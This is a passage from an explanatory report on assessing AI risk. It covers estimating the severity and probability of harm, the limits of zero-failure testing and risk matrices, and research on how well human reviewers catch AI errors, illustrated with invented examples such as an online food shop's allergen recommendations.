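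Listing the main harms separately, each with its own severity and probability, is therefore better than choosing one to represent the system. The shop can then leave most recommendations alone and concentrate on those that involve allergens. The list will be longer for AI agents, which can take many different actions.

Rating only the worst case can also make almost any system seem severe, because people can imagine some way for it to kill someone. A company that rates everything as severe has no way to decide where its reviewers should focus, so "credible" has to exclude some scenarios. A reasonable test is whether someone can describe each step from the wrong output to the harm without relying on a string of unlikely coincidences. A scenario in which a customer trusts a recommendation and doesn't read the label easily passes this test.

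### How far assessors agree

Two careful people can follow all this advice and still reach different ratings. *DisaBench* (2026), an evaluation of how language models harm disabled people, measured agreement among four raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.63 for whether a prompt was harmful, but only 0.43 to 0.56 for dimensions of severity. The raters' median scores for harmfulness ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. They agreed much less about whether a model's response was harmful when the harm was pity than when it was physical.

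This suggests that people are better at saying which of two harms is worse than at saying whether a harm is "high". A company could therefore rank its decisions by harm and then set a single cutoff, instead of asking each team to decide for itself what counts as "high".

Assessors often disagree only slightly, but a coarse scale magnifies the difference. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of an AI system's safeguards from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. If severity ratings vary as much as these safeguard scores, PDPC's matrix has a problem, because a one-level difference there separates low severity from high.

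More specific questions may help people judge severity. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people assessed 25 security threats to a system through which AI agents make payments. After practising on two examples, they rated each threat on 21 narrower factors, and the researchers calculated a severity band from those ratings. Pairs of raters' answers produced the same band 92.3% of the time. That figure isn't corrected for chance, so it would be less impressive if most of the threats fell into one band. And if the rubric omits something that affects severity, everyone who uses it will omit it too.

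Even experts can disagree widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and the scores of the strictest and most lenient differed greatly. The experts' scores for severity and likelihood of harm were also closely correlated (0.914), which suggests that they formed one overall impression of risk and used it for both scores. If a company's assessors do the same, they will rarely rate a system as high severity and low probability, even if many of its systems belong in that cell. The company could have different people rate severity and probability, or estimate probability from records of past errors.

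Agreement between raters may matter most for the most severe harms, but it isn't always good there. Raters in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) agreed well overall about how harmful the models' outputs were (alpha was 0.80), but disagreed notably about one model's most harmful outputs.

There is less evidence on whether consulting affected people changes the ratings. *DisaBench* cites a 2022 finding that people who are closer to a social group perceive harms to that group as more severe. Outsiders may therefore rate those harms too low, although the finding doesn't show that a company's assessors would revise their scores after hearing from the group. Krafft and Zweig propose a workshop in which all the main parties rate a system together and try to agree, but they acknowledge that the result depends on who takes part. They put China's planned "citizen score", as they understood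 it in 2019, at the most dangerous corner of their grid, but expected the Chinese government to rate its potential damage much lower because it saw a large benefit to society. More detailed definitions of severity would not have resolved that disagreement, which was over whether a benefit to the state can offset harm to the people it scores.

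## Estimating how often a wrong recommendation leads to harm

Serious harm from any one AI system is usually too rare for a company to estimate its probability by counting cases. The company can get a better estimate by multiplying the probabilities of four steps: the output is wrong, someone acts on it, nothing later stops it, and harm follows. This works if the company estimates each probability from cases in which the earlier steps happened. A bank, for example, needs to know how often its loan officers follow wrong scores, not how often they follow scores in general.

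### Small rates and large volumes

Suppose that an online food shop makes 1,000,000 recommendations a day, and that 1 in 100,000 offers an allergic customer something that contains her allergen. Customers buy 10% of these products, and 20% of the purchases cause a reaction. (The figures are invented.)

| Step | Rate | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| The shop makes a recommendation | | 1,000,000 |
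| It offers an allergen to an allergic customer | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| The customer buys the product | 10% | 1 |
| The purchase causes a reaction | 20% | 0.2 |

The last rate depends on both whether customers eat the food and whether they react to it. Some read the label at home and throw the food away, while others eat it without reacting.

The shop causes 73 reactions a year, although each recommendation has only a 1 in 5 million chance of causing one. A company that rates a probability as "low" should therefore write down whether it means per recommendation or per year.

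Any link can be the easiest to improve. A warning next to the "buy" button that halved these purchases would prevent as many reactions as halving the system's error rate. In other systems, one of the links is a human reviewer who catches some of the errors.

Multiplying separate averages gives a wrong estimate if one cause affects several links. If a supplier leaves nuts off a snack's ingredients list, the system recommends the snack to people with nut allergies, and reading the label doesn't protect them. Reactions to that snack would be more common than the shop would estimate by multiplying its averages.

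### Data for each link

| Link | Useful data | What the data miss |
|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong | Tests with known answers, checks of random live outputs | Rare errors, and errors nobody thought to look for |
| Someone acts on it | Purchases, approvals, overrides | Actions outside the company's systems |
| Nothing later stops it | Returns, cancellations, successful appeals | People who don't notice the mistake or don't know they can appeal |
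| Harm follows | Complaints, incident reports, insurance claims | Harm that victims don't report or can't trace to the system |

Most of these records come from people who chose to respond. A bank that reverses 2% of its refusals on appeal hasn't shown that the other 98% were right, because many of the applicants never appealed. Applicants don't appeal wrong approvals. Returns measure disappointment better than harm, since a customer who had an allergic reaction may not send back a half-eaten snack. If one in five such customers told the food shop, it would hear of about 15 of the 73 reactions. Complaints could later fall because there were fewer reactions or because the complaints form had become harder to find.

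Public incident databases have similar gaps. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, point out that these databases favour highly visible events. To turn a count of incidents into a rate, a researcher also needs to know how many systems were in use without an incident. Records of near misses, failures that someone caught before they took effect, would help separate the first link from the later ones. Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting near misses, but healthcare AI and content moderation have less standardised ones.

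### What a clean test proves

A system that showed no serious failures in testing may still fail seriously in use, because the test may have been too small to reveal the risk. A company may overlook this, as surgeons have. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, looked at published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the series were so small that the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one and 12 in 100 in another.

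The calculation uses a rule that Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983. If an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/*n*. An event with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of never occurring in *n* trials. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit, which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is above 30.

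To show that its error rate is below 1 in 100,000, the food shop would therefore need about 300,000 trials without a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact number as 299,572 and calculates how often smaller tests miss the problem. A system that fails on average once in 100,000 trials has a 90.5% chance of getting through 10,000 without a failure, and a 36.8% chance of getting through 100,000. Small tests are still informative about common failures, since 299 trials without a failure are enough to show that a rate is below 1%.

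Even a good system will often fail the larger test. If the shop's true error rate were half the limit, the shop would expect 1.5 failures in 300,000 trials and have only a 22% chance of seeing none. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) deals with this by setting two tolerances before the test, one for the chance of accepting a bad system and one for the chance of rejecting a good one. Limiting both takes more trials than the 3/*n* rule requires.

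The shop could save most of this effort by testing only recommendations to customers with allergies, since the failure can occur only there. If these make up 2% of all recommendations, an overall failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is a rate of 1 in 2,000 among them, which takes only 6,000 trials without a failure to rule out. But the shop has to know the share. If it is actually 4%, the same test result rules out only overall rates above 1 in 50,000.

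The 3/*n* rule also requires independent trials. Testers often write many versions of one question, and a system that handles one version well will probably handle the others too. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If the questions come in groups of 25 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, the effective number of trials is only about 29% of the actual number. The shop's 300,000 trials would then count as roughly 88,000 independent ones.

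A clean result also applies only to the kind of cases in the test. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to each other as they were to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tests represent deliberate attacks.

All of this assumes that the company knows which failure it is looking for. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance that the next session will contain a type of failure that testers haven't seen yet. A developer can check the estimate after every session and stop testing once it is low enough, a practice that would invalidate many ordinary statistical tests. They tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions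 with AI coding agents, in which they had found 538 types of failure. Getting the upper limit on the chance of a new type below 10% took about 3,000 sessions on average, even with perfect labelling of failures. A company that wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 would need far more testing than most could do.

A company can mislead itself by treating an upper limit as a best estimate. If the food shop doubled each of its three rates to be cautious, its estimate of reactions would be eight times too high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that multiplying such limits compounds the pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the test result with everything else the company knows about the event, because deliberately cautious figures may lead to worse decisions later. For instance, an inflated estimate for one system could draw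 reviewers away from another that does more harm.

### Changes after launch and shared errors

Most systems face many more cases in use than in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that test sets for language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. Failures too rare to appear in testing can therefore occur soon after launch.

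The cases also change. Li and colleagues note that people who volunteer to test a product may use it differently from the general public, and that users' tasks change over time. The food shop might start selling in a country with different labelling rules, or a supplier might add nuts to a recipe. The shop's 300,000 clean trials would not cover either change. The shop can correct for a new mix of customers by giving more weight to test results from the groups that have grown, but only if it tested enough people in those groups. Reweighting can't correct for a recipe introduced after the test.

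Errors that share a cause occur together. If ten shop assistants each misread a label now and then, their mistakes are spread over different products and days, but one wrong record in a recommendation system can lead it to recommend the same unsafe snack to every customer with a nut allergy on the same morning. Both kinds of error could average 0.2 allergic reactions a day over a year, but the system's error could cause 40 in one day, which can't be seen from the average.

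Companies that use the same model make the same mistakes, so an applicant whom one bank wrongly refuses may also be wrongly refused by every other bank that uses it. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that these shared mistakes can leave society worse off even when the scoring rule looks best to each company that adopts it.

Buying a second model from another developer may not help much. If two models are each wrong in 1% of cases, both are wrong in 1 case in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but in 1 in 100 if they fail on the same cases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of the answers may have been in the training data, which would affect the result. *The Subjectivity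 of Monoculture* (2026) adds that models can agree more often than chance would suggest simply because some questions are hard for all of them. This matters when judging whether developers have made their models too similar, but it matters less to a company that wants a backup, because a second model that fails on the same hard cases gives little protection whatever the reason.

### A formula for automation risk

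Srivastava and Sah turn a similar chain into a formula for the expected loss per decision:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, and it corresponds to the first link of the chain. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level *A*, which runs from 0 to 1, and it covers the other three links. E[S | H] is the average severity when harm occurs. Srivastava and Sah call the framework Bayesian and suggest that companies update their estimates as incidents accumulate, but the formula follows from ordinary rules of probability. If loss occurs only when there is harm, the expected loss is the probability of harm times its average severity. If harm occurs only after a failure, the probability of harm is P(F) times P(H | F, A).

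Separating the two probabilities is useful because a company can reduce either one, by making the model more accurate or by making failures easier to stop. Srivastava and Sah argue that companies spend too much on accuracy and too little on stopping failures. They derive how to split a budget so that another dollar would reduce the expected loss equally in either place. They also derive a condition for the level of automation with the lowest total cost.

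The formula leaves out the harm that people do by overruling correct outputs. It also assumes that the level of automation doesn't affect how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that this assumption may be false, for instance if a company tests an automated system less thoroughly.

They also prove that P(H | F, A) equals the probability that a wrong output takes effect, which a company can measure more easily than harm. But the proof assumes that every wrong output that takes effect causes harm. In the food shop, only one in five purchases of a wrongly recommended product causes a reaction, so this shortcut would overstate the number of reactions fivefold.

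Srivastava and Sah have not tested the framework on data. Their example is an imaginary lender that handles 1,000 applications a month, with a failure rate of 3% and an average loss of $50,000 when harm occurs. If 85% of failures go uncaught, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If reviewers catch 85% of failures, the expected loss falls to $225,000. The reviewers' success rate is an assumption, and most of the benefit depends on it.

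Srivastava and Sah apply their formula to a real case, Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release reactivated old code. They assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure would cause harm, and work backwards from the loss to a failure probability of about 98% for each release. This is a mistake, because the formula gives an average loss over many releases and $440 million was the loss from one. A firm whose releases failed 98% of the time would have gone bankrupt much sooner.

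Srivastava and Sah estimate that a proper test would need more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation. Experts would have to rate how automated each system was, and researchers would need to know how many similar systems had run without an incident. Srivastava and Sah leave this test to future work.

### What risk matrices get wrong

Many companies skip such calculations and place each risk in a matrix like PDPC's. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed the mathematics of these matrices and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Very different risks often end up in the same cell, and a matrix can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

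As an illustration, take a matrix that counts a probability as high from 1% and a loss as high from $1,000.

| Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (low) | $900,000 (high) | $8,100 | Medium |
| 90% (high) | $1,100 (high) | $990 | High |

The risk with the lower rating has an expected loss eight times as large and is the one that could bankrupt a small company. Different cut-offs would correct this pair but get others wrong. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve, while the cells of a matrix have straight edges, so some cells will always contain both larger and smaller risks than their neighbours.

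A risk matrix's errors are worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones common, as one would expect with most AI systems that companies are willing to use. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's example, in which frequency falls by the same amount as severity rises. Suppose that both are measured from 0 to 1, they always add up to 0.75, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard with severity 0.1 and frequency 0.65 gets a medium rating, although its risk (severity times frequency) is only 0.065. One with severity 0.35 and frequency 0.4 gets a low rating, although its risk is 0.14. Because the matrix rates the smaller risk higher, a company would rank such hazards more accurately at random.

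Vatanpour and colleagues looked for this reversal in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were rarer, but the matrix still put the larger risks in the higher category. The researchers found a reversal only after they added invented cases that followed the same pattern as the real ones. This is mildly reassuring, because the study covered few infections and the researchers judged severity themselves. The real data did confirm that a matrix hides large differences, since the biggest risk in the "low" category was 1,000 times the smallest.

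According to an international standard, users can't add up the risks in a matrix, so a low risk that occurs many times doesn't become a medium one. If the food shop rated its allergen problem per recommendation, the problem would therefore stay in the low-probability column whether the shop made a thousand recommendations a day or a million.

Defenders of matrices value them mainly as an aid to discussion. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, accepts that they have many limitations but finds them effective for getting timely results in a workshop. He also objects that the only table defining levels of consequence in Cox's article is a poor one, so some of the faults may come from bad design. PDPC's matrix doesn't define "low" or "high", so it can't be defended on those grounds.

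The two sides agree more than the title of Cox's article suggests. Cox concludes that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them. A matrix can distinguish the risk of a clothing recommendation from that of a cancer diagnosis, but it is much less reliable for comparing the risks of two systems that could both kill someone. In that case, a company should at least estimate how many people each system would harm in a year.

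## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

PDPC's matrix is useful only if a wrong recommendation does less harm when a person checks it first. In their lending example, Srivastava and Sah assumed that reviewers catch 85% of failures. Results from experiments have varied widely, and in some, people who checked an AI system's answers made more mistakes than the system would have made alone.

### Catch rate and false overrides

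A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake.

| | Final decision is right | Final decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is wrong** | Caught error | Missed error |
| **AI output is right** | Correct approval | False override |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects, so it depends only on the first row. If she notices a wrong output but replaces it with another wrong answer, the error counts as missed. A false override occurs when the reviewer replaces a correct output with a wrong one.

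Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if reviewers catch more errors than they add. Suppose that a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors, so that she corrects 30 and misses 20. If she also overrides 2% of the 950 correct outputs, she adds 19 mistakes, and the total falls from 50 to 39. If she overrides 4% of them, she adds 38, and the total rises to 58. (The figures are invented.)

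For a system with error rate *e* and a reviewer with catch rate *c*, review reduces the number of mistakes only if the false override rate is below *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*). This limit is about 3.2% in the example, but it falls to 0.6% if the system improves to a 1% error rate. A reviewer who reduced the number of mistakes with the old system may therefore increase it with the new one. The limit treats all mistakes as equally harmful, so an organisation that considers some worse than others also has to account for how much harm each kind does.

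### Recent experiments

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the medical sources it cited, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

CORA clearly helped the doctors, but they reviewed its answers poorly. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have scored higher if they had accepted every answer.

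| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **CORA wrong (92 cases)** | 31 | 61 |
| **CORA right (644 cases)** | 577 | 67 |

The catch rate was 34%, and the false override rate was 10%, about twice the break-even limit. Most false overrides came from doctors who kept their own wrong answer after seeing CORA's correct one.

CORA may do worse in a clinic. The questions came from public benchmarks that may have been in the underlying model's training data. On case reports published after training ended, a version of CORA built on a model from the same family scored only 62%. Those questions required free-text answers, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but doctors would have more errors to catch if CORA were that unreliable.

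Reviewers did better in a legal experiment. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in which the creditor can win because the debtor never responds. They asked 66 law students to check whether case files met seven legal requirements, and randomly gave some of the students an AI assistant's recommendations. The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although they accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. They also scored slightly higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

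The students probably did better partly because they could check the assistant's claims quickly. When it reported the date of a debtor's last payment, for example, it quoted the line in the file and linked to the page. A dermatologist has a harder job because she must decide whether a textbook passage supports a diagnosis. Among doctors who had been right when CORA was wrong, 23 of the 25 who thought none of the citations supported CORA kept their own answer, compared with only 8 of the 23 who thought one did. These numbers are small, and doctors who found CORA's answer convincing for other reasons may have judged its citations more favorably.

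In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment, in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. One group decided alone. A second had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

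The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either closely. Even when a system graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always accepting the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

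Yet the discriminatory system influenced them. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, whereas those who used the generic system discriminated against women. Staff who reject much of a system's advice may therefore still be influenced by it, and frequent overrides don't show that they are rejecting the right outputs. The experiment was artificial, since the "job" was adding up numbers and the professionals earned only a few euros, and real recruiters may take more care.

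*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk score's recommendations 70% of the time. But their error rates in predicting reoffending didn't differ significantly from those of judges without the score. Another study found that some judges outperform the algorithm. A court would have to measure individual judges' results to know which ones should override it.

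Some published rates of automation bias look reassuring only because they include cases in which the AI was right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), while correct advice led them to fix 29 mistakes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell after AI advice in 0.6% of observations. Both percentages are shares of all cases, so they don't measure how often reviewers caught the AI's errors. With a very accurate system, such a percentage would be low even if reviewers accepted every mistake.

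### Whether people and AI do better together

Earlier research found both problems. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

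Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to do well when the human alone was better than the AI, and badly when the AI was better.

Later trials with language models have mostly fitted this pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several of them. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed strongly alone. In a 2026 trial, doctors were more accurate with AI advice than with conventional resources, but they weren't clearly better than the AI alone. These trials are good evidence for giving doctors AI advice but weaker evidence for keeping a human in the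 loop as a safeguard, which depends on whether the doctor improves on the AI.

The results may not carry over to ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that the empirical research consists largely of controlled studies of artificial verification tasks. A doctor on a ward can talk to the patient, which should help her catch errors. But she may also be tired and have 30 other patients, and nobody is recording her answers as they would in a study, which could lead her to miss more.

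### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is partly a problem of attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and the military, which attributed over-reliance to how people divide their limited attention. Someone handling several tasks has little reason to keep checking one that seems reliable.

Human reviewers get worse at catching AI errors as systems improve. Someone who reviews 100 outputs a day from a system that is wrong once in 1,000 will see an error about once every two working weeks. Workshop participants in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) were told that organisations use only AI systems that are very good at their task, which makes the remaining errors hard to detect. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026)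 describes his own research on assistants that simply give people the answer. People relied on these assistants more over time, and this reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious errors when the assistants later gave wrong guidance.

Even without AI, reviewers can miss errors when they have too many cases. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt collection cases. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each, although a file averages 55 pages and has to meet more than a dozen requirements. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects that should have prevented judgment, but the court granted all six.

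Reviewers also need information that the system lacks or has misread. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors caught 31 errors, and in every case the doctor had already found the right answer alone. In the 44 cases where the doctor and CORA both started out wrong, no doctor ended up with the right answer. A loan officer who sees only the credit score and the data behind it has little basis for correcting the score, but one who has spoken to the applicant may know that the missed payments date from a stay in hospital.

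A reviewer may also accept advice she believes is wrong, because disagreeing puts her at risk. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this with a judge who must jail or release a defendant. Let *a* be the harm of jailing someone who would not have committed a crime, and *b* the harm of releasing someone who commits one. A judge who cares only about these harms releases the defendant if the probability of a crime is at most *a* / (*a* + *b*). If *a* is 1 and *b* is 4, this threshold is 20%.

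Suppose an algorithm recommends jail. If the judge releases the defendant anyway and he commits a crime, she faces a further personal penalty *d*, such as a scandal or an audit of her decisions. The threshold becomes *a* / (*a* + *b* + *d*). If *d* is 5, it falls to 10%, so she also jails defendants whose risk she puts between 10% and 20%. She has already weighed the algorithm's recommendation as evidence and thinks these defendants should go free, but what she learned about them in court doesn't change the outcome.

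The model is theoretical, so it can't show how large *d* is in a real court or company. But it implies that training reviewers to recognise errors won't be enough if they expect to suffer for acting on them.

### Legitimacy and blame

Some critics argue that requiring human review can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies with such a requirement. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, but that the requirement still reassures the public and officials. Governments can then adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without having to defend the algorithms themselves. PDPC's matrix can likewise tempt a company to consider the problem solved once it has rated a system as high severity and assigned someone to approve its outputs.

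The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports Green's doubts about reviewers. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of that research, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. But the law students did catch most of their assistant's errors, so review doesn't always fail. Green's proposal allows for this by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine both. A company could hold itself to the same standard before lowering its risk estimate on the basis of human review.

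A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also warns that oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. For example, an employee who has to approve 400 outputs a day is on record as having approved every mistake she missed, including those she had no time to find.

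Elish's argument complicates McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which reviewers face no extra personal penalty for approving a wrong output. If an employer also punishes approvals that turn out badly, a reviewer has less reason to defer to the system. But the threat of punishment doesn't give her more time or information, and she may protect herself by rejecting anything doubtful, which increases false overrides.

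### Review designs that help

Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's output can reduce automation bias. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that this kind of design can reduce over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate over-reliance, though. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, but still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA disagreed and was wrong. In the 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* summarises, AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses whether it came as a first or a second opinion, so the order may matter less than one might expect.

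Holmberg and colleagues think reviewers have difficulty because they must reason backwards from a recommendation they had no part in reaching. They discuss systems that instead present evidence for and against several possibilities without recommending one, or that ask reviewers questions about their own analysis. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether reviewers catch more errors with these designs.

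Judging first also takes about as long as doing the work without AI, so a company can do it only for some decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should withhold its recommendation when it is least certain. The reviewer then knows the case is borderline and can't be punished for ignoring a recommendation. HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, likewise concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement matters particularly in ambiguous cases.

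The break-even formula gives another reason to send reviewers fewer and harder cases. If the system is wrong in 30% of the cases they see and they catch 60% of its errors, they can override up to about 26% of its correct outputs before they do more harm than good. The limit was 3.2% when the system was wrong in 5% of cases. But if reviewers see only the harder cases, they never see the errors the system makes with confidence, just as they never see the money-laundering alerts that DBS's filter dismisses. A company should therefore also send reviewers a random sample of the confident outputs.

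More time probably helps reviewers, but the evidence is indirect. Law students working without AI had up to ten minutes a case and rejected 8 of 11 cases with defects that should have prevented judgment. The court had rejected none of the six such cases in its sample. The students also had 80 minutes of training and an explicit checklist, so time may not explain the whole difference. But they also found such a defect in 18% of the cases that had none. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make the pathologists accept wrong advice more often, but when they accepted it under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth.

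Reviewers also need the authority to override the AI. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, weren't willing to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An employer could give that guidance and promise that a reasoned override won't count against a reviewer if it turns out to be wrong. This advice rests on theory and a few interviews, so it is less certain than the advice about which cases to review.

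Small procedural choices can undermine that authority. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to AI agents from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests that companies could require reviewers of high-risk actions to write a justification before they approve or reject. It is important that the requirement covers both decisions, because if only rejections need a justification, disagreeing takes more work than approving and reviewers will probably do it less.

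### How an organisation can measure its own review

A company has as much reason to test its human reviewers as its AI models. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need direct evaluation.

The easiest figures to collect are the override rate (how often reviewers reject or change an output) and response times. IMDA recommends tracking both and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from the norm. It warns that a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and that short response times may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue.

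Neither figure alone shows how well a reviewer catches errors, since even an attentive reviewer has little to override if the system is good. For example, three reviewers might each check 1,000 outputs and override nine (these figures are also invented).

| | Wrong outputs | Caught | Missed | False overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, attentive reviewer | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9% |
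| Poor system, inattentive reviewer | 100 | 9 | 91 | 0 | 0.9% |
| Good system, poor reviewer | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0.9% |

A manager who saw only the last column couldn't tell them apart. A target for overrides would make things worse, because a reviewer could meet it by rejecting correct outputs.

To distinguish them, the company needs cases in which it knows the right answer. It can insert some deliberately wrong outputs, or seeded errors, among the real ones and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The company must make sure that a seeded error never takes effect, even if the reviewer approves it. It should also tell reviewers that it uses seeded errors, but not which outputs they are.

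Seeded errors are informative only if they resemble real ones. An absurd diagnosis that any doctor would notice will make the catch rate look better than it is, so a company should use errors that its system has made. Seeding also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers more alert than usual. The company can limit this effect by seeding errors less often, but it will then take longer to get a reliable estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 67% to 89%.

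To find false overrides, which seeded errors don't reveal, the company can have a second person decide a sample of the overridden cases without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. If reviewers record their own answers before seeing the AI's output, the company can also count how often they abandon a correct answer after seeing it, as Chanda and colleagues did.

Response times are most useful for finding reviews too fast to be real, such as a ten-second check of a 55-page file. When the time is plausible, faster isn't necessarily worse, since the law students who used the assistant were both faster and more accurate. It is more worrying when a reviewer spends as little time on the seeded errors she misses as on routine approvals, because she probably didn't examine them.

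A company should repeat these tests, because reviewers may not yet trust the system when they are first tested. Spatola recommends checking whether people can still detect failures after repeated exposure to the system. The company should also test again when the model is updated, because the new version may make errors that reviewers haven't learned to recognise. If it makes fewer errors overall, fewer false overrides are acceptable.

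## Choosing the level of human involvement

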